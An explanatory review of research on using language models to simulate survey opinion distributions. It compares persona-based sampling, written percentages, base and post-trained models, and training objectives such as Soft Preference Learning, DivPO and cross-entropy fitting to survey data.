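Researchers often want to simulate a survey because no one has asked the question yet. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs statistics about a country's population but no data on its opinions.

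A language model first chooses which attributes matter for a question. The method always includes age and gender, and the model can add education, religion and ethnicity. The method then forms every combination of these attributes and multiplies their population shares to estimate the size of each group. If 40 per cent of adults are over 60 and 30 per cent have a degree, it estimates that 12 per cent are over 60 and have a degree. But if only 15 per cent of the over-60s have degrees, the true figure is 6 per cent. Another prompt removes implausible combinations.

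For each remaining group, the model writes a persona and several perspectives that such a person might hold. A model then predicts an answer distribution from each perspective. Averaging these gives the group's distribution, and averaging across groups gives the country's.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 28,763 country-question pairs from GlobalOpinionQA. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance from the survey answers, so lower is better. Modular Pluralism is an earlier method that averages the outputs of models trained on text from different communities.

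| Model | Only the country named | Modular Pluralism | Groups weighted by population | Groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.288 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.275 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.275 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.284 | 0.276 |

Giving every group the same weight worked slightly better than weighting the groups by population, although population weights should work better if the predictions for the groups are accurate. The predictions were worse for larger groups, so population weights put more emphasis on the larger errors. The rough estimates of group size could also have contributed. Wu and colleagues don't recommend equal weights as a general rule.

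Most of the improvement came from having several perspectives per group. Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to compare the full method with a version that had one perspective per group, on the questions for which they could reconstruct group-level answers from survey records.

| Version | Distance for countries | Distance for groups |
|---|---|---|
| One perspective per group | 0.314 | 0.381 |
| Several perspectives per group | 0.211 | 0.267 |

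The gain at group level matters because better national totals could have come from errors that cancelled out. The results are still less accurate for groups than for countries. The records covered 79 per cent of the simulated groups.

The sampling settings may explain part of the gain. Wu and colleagues report calculating the answer distributions at a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60/40 preference into 98/2. Each perspective then puts nearly all its probability on one answer, so a group with one perspective has almost no variance within it.

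Some of the improvement could also come from flatter predictions, and the main comparisons don't include a uniform baseline. Wu and colleagues found the largest gains on questions where no option had more than 60 per cent of people's answers. On more one-sided questions, their predictions were about as concentrated as those of the other methods, which is evidence against indiscriminate flattening. Varied perspectives without demographic groups also generally matched the surveys less well than the full method.

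In another experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced Mistral-7B, the small model that wrote the personas and perspectives, with the larger Qwen3-32B, and kept the same model for predicting answers. The new perspectives varied more, but the distance between the predicted answers and the survey answers rose from 0.268 to 0.279, and from 0.255 to 0.310 on the subset of questions about health and the environment.

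## Sampling an opinion distribution and describing it

Pooling the answers of simulated respondents makes sense only if each reply is a draw from the range of answers that such a person might give. Jang, Kim and Lee tested this assumption in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. Their first prompts stated the desired shares, so the task required no knowledge of people. The researchers told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time. GPT-4o answered A all 200 times they sent this prompt at temperature 1.

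With the two percentages swapped, the model answered B all 200 times. The percentages affected only which single option it gave. In another prompt, the instruction was to answer 1 in half of cases, 5 in the other half, and never 2, 3 or 4. The model always answered 1, which avoided the excluded numbers but did not produce the even split.

A higher temperature can't fix this because the token probabilities are too lopsided. With no instruction about shares, A was about 670 times as likely as B. The 70/30 instruction raised that ratio to about 2.5 million. Producing a 70/30 split from there would require a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, which would still leave A about 1,600 times as likely as B.

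### One answer per call or the whole distribution

Jang and colleagues then compared eight prompts that asked for one answer per call with two that asked for the whole distribution. The five target distributions were an even choice between five numbers, a fair coin, the 70/30 split and two uneven five-way splits. The table shows seven of the ten prompts.

| Prompt | Average TV from the target |
|---|---|
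| Plain request for one answer | 0.52 |
| Report of how far off the model's earlier answers were | 0.47 |
| Twenty example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Instruction to reason silently in steps | 0.43 |
| Instruction to draw a random number and look up the answer | 0.48 |
| Request for a list of 20 answers | 0.03 |
| Request for percentages | 0.03 |

Because the prompts specified the targets, the model had to do little more than copy them when writing the percentages. The remaining error of 0.03 probably comes from sampling rather than the model. The researchers used ordinary software to draw 200 answers from the written percentages, and 200 draws from the exact targets would miss them by about 0.04 on average.

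The lists are not random draws either. Across ten lists for the same target, the 20 answers came in almost the same order each time, and the coin lists tended to alternate between heads and tails. The model seems to compose each list to have the right proportions. When the researchers asked for a list of only one answer, the answers again missed the target as badly as before, with total variation distances of 0.30 to 0.60.

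The random-number prompt told the model to pick a number between 0 and 1 and to answer A if it was below 0.70, which would give A 70% of the time if the numbers were uniformly random. But the numbers GPT-4o wrote for this task were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so the rule gave A every time. On two of the other targets, the model usually gave an answer that didn't follow from the number it had written.

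*String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports much better results with a related method. The model writes a random string of characters, then applies a fixed rule to it to get an answer, such as adding up the characters' code numbers and taking a remainder. The paper reports near-ideal agreement with stated probabilities for highly capable models, and finds that the randomness improves as the reasoning gets longer. A long string may work where a single number fails because it combines many slightly unpredictable choices. So some post-trained models can sample from a stated distribution, but the method needs the correct shares as an input.

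Newer models differ in how much their answers vary. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 per cent of calls and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200. GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, made up only 11 per cent of its answers. On the 70/30 split, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time, while GPT-5.4 gave its more common answer in 77 per cent of calls, a total variation distance (TV) of 0.07. But on one of the five-way targets, GPT-5.4 had a TV of 0.50.

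The error can also go the other way. In *Sample What You Say*, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave a 68 per cent probability of heads for a coin that should land on heads 0.5 per cent of the time. The model could correctly state the type and parameters of most of the test distributions. The best remedy that didn't involve training removed only 19 per cent of its sampling error, and larger untrained models did no better.

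### How the failure grows during post-training

To find out where the failure comes from, Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The average TV rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. They also tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 after each stage of its training.

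| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average TV from the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After example replies | 0.321 |
| After preference training | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |

Each training stage builds on the previous one, so the table shows where the error grew, but not how much each kind of training would add on its own. Further training does not always increase the error. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on a lot of additional text and code, without instruction training, scored 0.168, slightly better than the original base model.

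One weakness of these comparisons is that the base models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the post-trained models saw none. Jang and colleagues addressed this in another experiment by keeping the prompt the same and changing only the weights. They took the difference between Qwen2.5's base and post-trained weights and added different amounts of it to the base model. The TV was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all of it, and 0.519 with 1.25 times the difference.

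Post-training clearly makes answers more concentrated, but the base models' scores are weak evidence that these models can follow a stated distribution. Two of the five targets are uniform, and a model that gave every option equal probability would average 0.18 over all five, which is better than any of the original base models. On the two uneven five-way targets, where such a model would score 0.40 and 0.30, the three base models compared above scored between 0.30 and 0.37.

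The steady decline may not hold for larger models. On SimBench, which scored written percentages, preference training helped the two larger OLMo-2 models.

### One described distribution against 100 personas

Survey questions test whether a model can estimate what share of people chose each answer, as well as whether it can sample from a distribution, which is all that a prompt stating the target distribution tests. Jang and colleagues chose 100 OpinionQA questions with five ordered options and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 personas, with six attributes distributed as in a Pew survey. A persona's answer rarely changed when a question was repeated, and 57 of the 100 persona-question pairs tested this way gave the same answer every time.

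The pooled answers had an average TV of 0.46 from Pew's results. The personas might not have represented the population, so the researchers also drew 100 real respondents for each question from those who had answered it, and described them in the same format. The TV was 0.48, which is not significantly different. They then asked GPT-4o once per question, without personas, for the percentages it expected from the population. This described distribution had a TV of 0.22.

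Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its described distribution was closer to Pew's than the pooled personas were, with a total variation distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49. Three small open models also matched Pew better when describing the distribution, both on these 100 questions and on 24 others with two to four options.

However, the comparison has no uniform baseline. Uniform guesses can score fairly well on Pew questions, so some of the advantage of describing the distribution may come from giving more even percentages. A total variation distance of 0.22 is also too large for the estimates to replace a survey on most questions.

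### Varying the prompt

Some simulations need a separate answer from each persona, for example because the simulated people later talk to each other. For these, Jang and colleagues propose varying the prompt from one persona to the next. Each call randomly combines one of four option orders, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three positions for the persona in the prompt, giving 36 possible versions. This takes no more calls than the usual method, because each persona still answers once.

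This lowered GPT-4o's TV from 0.46 to 0.36. The gains were larger for three open models.

| Model | Fixed prompt | Varied prompts | Described distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

On 13 questions used for development, changing only the order or only the phrasing lowered GPT-4o's TV by about 0.06. Changing both lowered it by 0.105, and also moving the persona lowered it almost no further. The method also helped when the personas matched the actual respondents.

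This is evidence that variety can improve a match. On 20 questions, the researchers measured how much the varied prompts raised the entropy of each persona's repeated answers, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Each additional nat was associated with a TV reduction of 0.27 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). The average increase was 0.42 nats, and the match did not improve on questions where the entropy barely rose.

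But almost any added spread would lower the TV of a model whose answers are so concentrated. Each answer that moves from the overused option to one the model still underuses lowers the TV by that answer's full share. Suppose people divide 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent over five options, and a model always chooses the third. The TV is 0.80. If software replaced half of the model's answers with random picks from the five options, the shares would be 10, 10, 60, 10 and 10 per cent, and the TV would be 0.40. Replacing all of them would lower it to 0.15, even though the random picks contain no information about what anyone thinks.

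Raising the temperature to 1.5 added only 0.07 nats of entropy, but the total variation distance fell by 0.21 per nat, close to the 0.27 per nat for varied prompts. The average match seems to depend more on how much entropy is added than on where it comes from.

The researchers also changed spaces, punctuation and the opening words of the prompt, which had almost no effect on the TV. But these trivial edits added almost no entropy, so the test doesn't show whether uninformative variety would help. A stricter control would replace answers at random until the entropy had risen by 0.42 nats.

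### Three tests for structure

Jang and colleagues ran three tests of whether the added variety is more than noise. The first compared personas who lean Democratic with those who lean Republican on 50 questions. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 27 questions with the fixed prompt and on 33 with varied prompts. The number of questions on which every persona gave the same answer fell from six to two. Replacing answers at random would have made the groups more alike, so this result is evidence that the added variety isn't pure noise. It doesn't show that the groups differed in the right direction or by the right amount.

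The second test measured the gap between the parties in the model's answers to 25 questions. The correlation between this gap and the one in Pew's data rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the share of questions on which the gap had the right sign rose from 64 to 76 per cent. This is the most relevant of the three results because it compares the model with people. But the rise from 64 to 76 per cent is a difference of only three questions, which could easily be due to chance.

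The third test was whether the pooled answers moved towards the distribution the model had described or towards a uniform one. For Qwen3-8B, the total variation distance between the pooled answers and the described distribution fell from 0.51 to 0.29, while their distance from uniform was 0.36 after the change. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

A model's answers can pass this test through random variation alone. Suppose a model describes a population as 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent but always picks the third option when it answers the question. The TV between its answers and its description is 0.60. Replacing half of the answers with options picked uniformly at random gives 10, 10, 60, 10 and 10 per cent, which is 0.20 from the description and 0.40 from uniform. The answers are now much closer to the description than before, and closer to it than to uniform, even though the replacements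 were random. This happens whenever the model's usual answer is also the one it describes as most common.

The tests also don't show why a new order or phrasing changes an answer that otherwise never varies. The new prompt may shift the model's preference before it selects an option. Suppose a model scores "agree" 1 point above "disagree" for one persona and 3 points above for another. With a fixed prompt, it always answers "agree" for both. If each new prompt shifts the gap by a uniformly random amount between −4 and 4 points, the model answers "disagree" in three eighths of the calls for the first persona and one eighth for the second. The shifts contain no information about the personas, but they reveal a difference between the two that the fixed prompt had hidden.

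If this account is right, varied prompts can bring out real differences between groups and still get the shares wrong. In the example, the shares depend on how strongly the prompts shift the model, not on how many people disagree. Varied prompts also made some matches worse, raising Qwen2.5-7B's TV from 0.15 to 0.22 on eight two-option questions.

### Three ways of eliciting a distribution

Meister and colleagues found a similar gap earlier. They compared three ways of getting an opinion distribution from a model simulating a group: reading its token probabilities, having it write a sequence of 30 answers in one reply, and having it write percentages. In a preliminary test, the prompt stated a biased coin's chance of heads. The token probabilities were far from the stated chance, while the sequences and percentages were much closer.

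They then used questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, plus a new set in which Americans had rated how likely they were to read particular books. The table gives the average TV distance from the groups' answers. A uniform guess scored 0.363.

| Model | Token probabilities | 30 answers in one reply | Written percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
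| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic Opus | not reported | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Anthropic Haiku | not reported | 0.309 | 0.254 |

Every model did best with written percentages. Raising the temperature improved GPT-4's token probabilities to 0.273 but Llama's only to 0.469. The difference between the last two columns, which Meister and colleagues call the knowledge-to-simulation gap, ranged from 9 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44 per cent for Opus.

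Part of that gap could come from chance error in a sequence of only 30 answers. If models compose their sequences the way GPT-4o composed its lists, the middle column also doesn't measure sampling in the usual sense. Thirty answers in one reply can have the right proportions even if 30 separate calls would all return the same answer.

The distributions the models described were only about as accurate as people's guesses. On OpinionQA and the book questions, crowd workers who estimated how a group would answer had a total variation distance (TV) of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 and 0.259 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Meister and colleagues don't find this encouraging, because people are known to misjudge what the other party thinks, and nobody would accept a survey that asked respondents to guess other people's answers.

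Having a model describe a distribution doesn't remove stereotypes either. When the prompt named a group but gave none of its real answers, the models predicted on average that 25 per cent of Democrats would be very likely to read a given book, when the actual figure was 12 per cent. Adding five of the group's real answer distributions to the prompt reduced this error considerably.

### Verbalized sampling

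Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use a similar request to make replies more varied. For example, a user asks for several jokes, each with a probability, instead of one joke. The lists may be much alike from one reply to the next, but each contains several different jokes.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety in ordinary replies mainly to the people who rate them, who tend to prefer familiar text. Training on these ratings favours the most typical reply. This can't be the whole explanation, because in experiments by Jang and colleagues, OLMo-2's error had already grown after training on example replies, before any training on preferences. Mistral's error also grew, and its developers describe its post-training as using examples without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

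For a survey question, asking a model for every option with its probability is nearly the same as asking for percentages. On the 100 OpinionQA questions, Jang and colleagues found a total variation distance (TV) of 0.23 for verbalized sampling and 0.22 for their own wording, a difference that could be due to chance.

Asking for probabilities may add little variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions with many answers. With up to 50 answers allowed, the plain request covered 89.8 per cent of the possible answers for GPT-4o, and verbalized sampling covered 84.3 per cent. For Llama 8B, verbalized sampling led by about one percentage point. These scores measure coverage of the possible answers, but matching a population also requires the right probabilities.

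### Descriptions that differ from the model's own answers

A model can describe a population's opinions well and still give answers that don't fit its description. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues asked three open models to simulate people from 66 countries and regions, and compared the percentages the models wrote with the token probabilities of their answers. The most likely option differed between the two on 37 per cent of questions from the World Values Survey.

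The described distributions scored 0.84 to 0.88 on OpinionQA's scale, while the token probabilities scored 0.77 to 0.80. But the descriptions were hardly better at identifying the public's most common answer. Liu and colleagues scored each most likely option by its distance from that answer, with 1 for an exact match. The token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.81 and the descriptions 0.77 to 0.81. The descriptions therefore did better on OpinionQA's scale because of how they spread the remaining probability across the other answers.

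Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two. If B is the distribution from the token probabilities and K the described one, the mixture is

D = wB + (1 − w)K

They choose the weight w so that D usually has the same most likely option as B without moving too far from K. Suppose a model's token probabilities for two options are 95 and 5 per cent, and its description gives them 40 and 60 per cent. Any weight above about 0.18 makes the first option the most likely in D.

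In tests on six models and three sets of survey questions, the mixture favoured the same answer as the token probabilities on 95.6 per cent of questions, compared with 71.6 per cent for the described distributions. The mixture matched people's answers less well than the descriptions did, with an average TV of 0.338 compared with 0.288, even though its entropy was closer to people's. On a scale from 0 to 1, average entropy was 0.85 for the descriptions, 0.73 for the mixture and 0.75 for people.

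The mixture has no obvious use. It loses accuracy as an estimate of public opinion, and it doesn't describe the model because the model doesn't produce that distribution. Liu and colleagues measure success as agreement with the model's favourite minus TV. This weights the two equally, and other weights could lead to a different choice. The mixture does lower Mongolia's misleadingly high rank for OLMo-3.1-32B from second to tenth.

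The warning about descriptions is more useful than the mixture. Liu and colleagues slightly overstate it when they say that a model never outputs the described favourite, because that is true only if the model always gives its most likely answer, as at temperature 0. Their token probabilities also come from prompts that ask the model to simulate a group, so they don't measure what it tells an ordinary user.

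### Base models as respondents

If post-training makes a model worse at sampling opinions but leaves it able to describe their distribution, the best model may depend on the task. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested this with three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 economics questions from a 2019 Pew survey. In the method they call emulation, each model gave 100 free-text replies per question without seeing the answer options, and another model assigned the replies to options. In estimation, the models wrote percentages for the options. The researchers used both methods for the public and for six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants.

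The table gives the average TV. A uniform guess scored 0.271.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were much better at giving individual answers, even though the researchers sampled the post-trained ones at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. The post-trained models were better at estimating in two of the three pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, had the lowest TV of all, 0.142.

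By TV, the base models' answers were hardly better than a uniform guess, which raises the same suspicion as in the census test. Their advantage was clearer by Wasserstein distance, where they averaged 0.415 to 0.457, compared with 0.582 for uniform, so many of their errors put answers on an option close to the right one.

The differences between groups are better evidence that the base models' answers contain information, because a model that gave uniform answers for everyone would show no differences. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of the six groups. The 15 distances had roughly the same order in the base models' answers as in the human data, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, but were about 70 per cent as large. For post-trained models, the correlations were 0.35 to 0.59, and the distances were about twice as large as in the human data. If the real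 TV between two groups is 0.30, it would be about 0.21 in a typical base model's answers and about 0.60 in a typical post-trained model's.

These results come from fairly small models and cover one topic, on which the parties differ strongly. The analysis excluded about 13 to 21 per cent of the base models' replies because they didn't fit any option. The model that classified the replies agreed with a human reader 74 per cent of the time. Outsiders can't run the base versions of many of the strongest commercial models, so it's unclear whether the trade-off persists in those models.

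### The distribution each use requires

A researcher estimating a population's opinions needs the share of people who give each answer, not simulated individuals. On the evidence so far, the best way to get those shares from a model is usually to ask a capable post-trained one to describe the distribution, preferably with some of the group's real answers to related questions in the prompt. The researcher still has to check the description against a uniform guess and some real data. Jang and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the description in advance for a new population with no survey results.

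Simulating individuals is harder because the answers must vary correctly within each group and also fit together for each person. Meister and colleagues suggest having the model write the percentages and using a separate sampler to draw from them. If the percentages are right, this gives the right variety of answers to each question, but it can break the links between questions. Suppose half of a group supports both a new tax and a new benefit, and the other half opposes both. If software draws the two answers separately, about half of the simulated people will support one policy and oppose the other, although no real person in the group does. Including a simulated person's earlier answers in the next prompt could preserve the link.

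For simulations that need text, researchers can instead use a base model that replies as a participant. If only a post-trained model is available, varying the prompts is an easy improvement. Either way, researchers should compare the model's answers with real people's answers within each group as well as overall.

To find out what a chatbot tells its users, researchers need to collect its replies to the kinds of questions users ask, with the product's normal settings and no persona, and classify each reply by the position it takes. Its estimates of public opinion don't show which positions it takes with users, and neither do its answers when asked to simulate a Democrat. A chatbot could correctly report that 70 per cent of people favour a policy and 30 per cent oppose it, and still argue for the policy in every conversation.

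## Training for variety and training on survey data

Further training changes a model's weights, while prompts, personas and sampling settings don't. Training can therefore replace the model's most likely answer with another, which a higher temperature can't do on a multiple-choice question. Whether training brings the answers closer to a population's opinions depends on which opinion distribution scores best under the training objective. Several recent objectives reward varied answers, while others reward answers that fit survey data.

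### What reward training converges to

If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, sᵢ the starting model's share and qᵢ the trained model's share, the penalised reward objective from the SimBench discussion is

J(q) = Σ qᵢrᵢ − β Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/sᵢ)

where β is the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't increase J, so the derivative rᵢ − β log(qᵢ/sᵢ) − β must be the same for every answer. Solving for qᵢ gives

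qᵢ = sᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Z

where Z makes the shares add up to one. This is Dierking and colleagues' formula, with 1/β in place of their β.

The rewards usually come from people's choices between two replies. The standard Bradley-Terry model assumes that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). If a share p of raters prefers A, the best-fitting rewards differ by log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of that choice. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, use this to work out what the trained model does when raters disagree. Its odds of giving A rather than B are

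q_A/q_B = (s_A/s_B) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

The trained model's odds exactly match the population's in one special case, when the starting model gives both answers equally often, β is 1, and the rewards equal the log-odds of the population's choices. In practice, all three conditions usually fail.

Starting models are rarely uniform, and training can move even a model that already matches the population away from it. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A and the starting model also gives A 60 per cent of the time. With β = 1, training multiplies the two sets of odds, and A's share rises to 69 per cent. If the starting model gives A only 30 per cent of the time, A's share after training is 39 per cent, so the model still favours the less popular answer.

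Developers also set β far below 1. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the population's odds to a power between 10 and 100. With β = 0.1 and a uniform starting distribution, an 80 per cent majority becomes 99.9999 per cent of the model's answers, and a 60 per cent majority becomes 98 per cent. Raising β to 1 would weaken this effect but would also keep the model close to its starting point, which would defeat much of the training's purpose.

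The rewards are probably the hardest of the three to get right. Raters judge which reply is better, and they can prefer a well-argued reply whose conclusion they reject. They are seldom a representative sample of any population. They also make mistakes. In HH-RLHF, a public set of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, raters disagree 37 per cent of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is thought to be random error. Where it is, exaggerating the majority's preference can help, because it removes some of the noise, as a majority vote would.

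When a question has more than two answers, a model trained on accurate pairwise choices from a representative sample can still give answers in the wrong proportions. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank three policies in the order A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them C, B, A. The other 20 per cent put B first and split evenly over which policy comes second. B beats each of the others by 60 to 40, and A ties with C. The Bradley-Terry model fits these choices perfectly. With β = 1 and a starting model that chooses each policy equally often, the trained model would choose B 43 per cent of the time, although only 20 per cent of people would pick it in a survey. Slocum and colleagues' result for several answers excludes such cases by assuming a particular model of how people rank options.

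### Separating spread from the pull of the starting model

The KL penalty does two jobs. It equals H(q, s) − H(q), where H(q) is the entropy of the trained model's answers and H(q, s) = −Σ qᵢ log sᵢ is their cross-entropy with the starting model. The entropy term keeps the answers spread out, and the cross-entropy term keeps them close to what the starting model would say. Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives each term its own weight and maximises

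Σ qᵢrᵢ + αH(q) − βH(q, s)

The best distribution is then proportional to sᵢ^(β/α) · exp(rᵢ/α). If α equals β, this is ordinary reward training. If α is 1 and β is small, the distribution preserves the population's odds and the starting model has little influence. The table shows the share of A when 60 per cent of people prefer A to B and the rewards fit their choices exactly.

| Weights | Uniform start | A starts at 30% | A starts at 60% |
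|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty, β = 0.1 | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| Ordinary penalty, β = 1 | 60% | 39% | 69% |
| Separate weights, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 88% | 83% | 90% |
| Separate weights, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 60% | 58% | 61% |

Only the KL penalty preserves any spread in the model's outputs, so it is slightly misleading for Slocum and colleagues to blame it for the loss of variety. Variety is lost because a penalty coefficient β small enough to let the model change also gives very little weight to entropy.

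Raising α while keeping β fixed has the same effect as applying a temperature of α/β to whole replies. Cao and colleagues called this impractical during sampling, and Soft Preference Learning avoids the problem by building it into training. It also avoids much of the nonsense that comes from raising the temperature token by token. In tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct, it gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than ordinary temperature on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a variety measure. It did better on six of the nine when compared with sampling rules that also discard unlikely tokens.

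The evidence that Soft Preference Learning represents more political views comes from the Political Compass test, which has 60 statements about economic and social questions. The researchers collected 32 free-text replies to each statement, and GPT-4o mini rated each reply from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). For the median statement, the ratings had about the same standard deviation with Soft Preference Learning at α/β = 2 as with an ordinary preference-trained model at a temperature of 1.4. Both varied more than the ordinary model at temperature 1. Of the two, Soft Preference Learning gave more coherent replies.

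This experiment measures variety and involves no population. With β = 0.1, a ratio of 2 also means α = 0.2, far from the α = 1 at which the proportional result holds. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a question about income inequality on which people split 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent, and they object to a model that gives the first answer 99 per cent of the time. With a uniform start and rewards that fit those shares, a model trained at α = 0.2 would give that answer 99.2 per cent of the time.

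The paper found that quality drops as α approaches 1, so it recommends an intermediate value. Larger values did bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy on two sets of factual questions, but that is different from matching the spread of opinions in a population.

### Rewarding rare answers

Soft Preference Learning at least takes its target from people, using the share of raters who prefer each reply. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed the training data instead. Their method, DivPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one "chosen" and one "rejected", usually those with the highest and lowest rewards. DivPO selects each pair as follows.

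1. Sample a number of replies to the same prompt from the model.
2. Score each reply with a reward model.
3. Put the replies near the top of the reward range in one pool and those near the bottom in another. A setting, ρ, determines how much of the range each pool covers.
4. Choose the most unusual reply from the top pool and reject the least unusual one from the bottom pool.

A reply can count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability, because it contains words that are rare among the samples, or because another language model judges it to be unusual. With ρ at 0 per cent the method selects the same pairs as DPO, and at 50 per cent the pools include every reply. The training loss for a chosen reply c and a rejected reply d is the usual one,

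−log σ(β log[q(c)/s(c)] − β log[q(d)/s(d)])

where σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the chosen reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Suppose the top pool for a question about a new tax contains three replies in favour and one against, and the bottom pool contains two in favour and one against. If the measure of unusualness reflects the position each reply takes, DivPO chooses the good reply against the tax and rejects a poor one in favour. It would select the same pair whether 90 per cent of the public favoured the tax or 10 per cent did. If the public were split 75 to 25, as the top pool is, training would move the model away from a split it already matched. Human preferences may have shaped the reward model, but only as judgments of how good replies are.

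Lanchantin and colleagues say they want all high-reward replies to have similar probabilities, so their ideal is a uniform distribution over good answers. In their main experiment, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for random people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before training, more than 10 per cent were called Astrid. Every reply in the correct format got the same reward, so they chose a reply with a rare attribute and rejected one with a common attribute.

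The researchers collected 10,000 replies and measured diversity as the number of different names, cities or occupations divided by the number of valid replies. The best version of DivPO raised average diversity by up to 30 per cent over the original model and up to 45.6 per cent over DPO. On a story-writing task, diversity rose by 74.6 per cent. Gains this large are useful to anyone who wants fresh characters, but a simulated survey with equal numbers of nurses and astronauts would misrepresent a country's workforce, which has many more nurses.

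*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that jointly rewards quality and differences in meaning. It uses determinantal point processes, which also worked well for selecting reviews. Like DivPO's, its objective has no term for how common each view is among people.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, use the training text as a reference. They pretrain a model on documents that begin with notes about their content, such as the topic and the people mentioned. During post-training on example replies, they leave the notes out of the loss, so the model learns how to reply without learning a narrower choice of subjects. Given a prompt, the trained model first writes its own notes and then a reply that fits them. For stories, this closed about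 85 per cent of the gap in variety between a 2.5-billion-parameter post-trained model and its base version. The reference is at least a real distribution, but it reflects what people write about, and a model can match those topics without matching a population's opinions.

### Several views inside one reply

All these methods assume that post-training removes variety worth keeping. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that much of this variety reappears within single, longer replies. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, drawing five replies to each. On the controversial questions, the chat version's replies averaged 412 words, up from 37, and vocabulary overlap between replies to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36.

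To test whether the chat model had lost anything useful, the researchers had GPT-4 rate how fully its reply to each open-ended question covered each of the base model's replies. GPT-4 also rated how helpful the base model's replies were. The replies with the most information missing from the chat model's reply tended to be unhelpful. The researchers conclude that most of the lost variety was poor or irrelevant text, and that the chat model combines much of the rest in one reply.

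GPT-4 classified the replies to the controversial questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model usually took one side. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and its five replies to a question were more consistent with each other. In the terms of the 2024 roadmap, the chat model was more Overton-pluralistic and less distributionally pluralistic than the base model.

Balanced replies are a good answer to the complaint that chat models hide minority views, but they don't restore a match with public opinion. Suppose 55 per cent of people answer "yes", 35 per cent "no" and 10 per cent "it depends", and a model always explains both sides. All its answers fall into the last category, so their total variation distance (TV) from the public's answers is 0.90. The model might give the same reply if people were split 95 to 5, so a reader couldn't infer the shares from it.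 The study also checked whether the chat model covered what the base model said, not what people think. Balanced replies don't help when the task requires a choice, as Taubenfeld and colleagues' dilemmas did.

### Fitting the survey answers themselves

A developer who wants a match can train on the survey, using the same cross-entropy loss as in the training of base models. If people's shares are pᵢ, the loss is

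L(q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's shares match the survey's. For a population that splits 60/40, the loss is 0.97 bits if the model also splits 60/40, 1.00 if it splits 50/50 and 1.42 if it splits 90/10. Maximizing average reward alone would instead lead to a 100/0 split, and giving all good answers equal probability would lead to 50/50. The training data can be individual respondents' answers rather than percentages, because the loss is the same on average.

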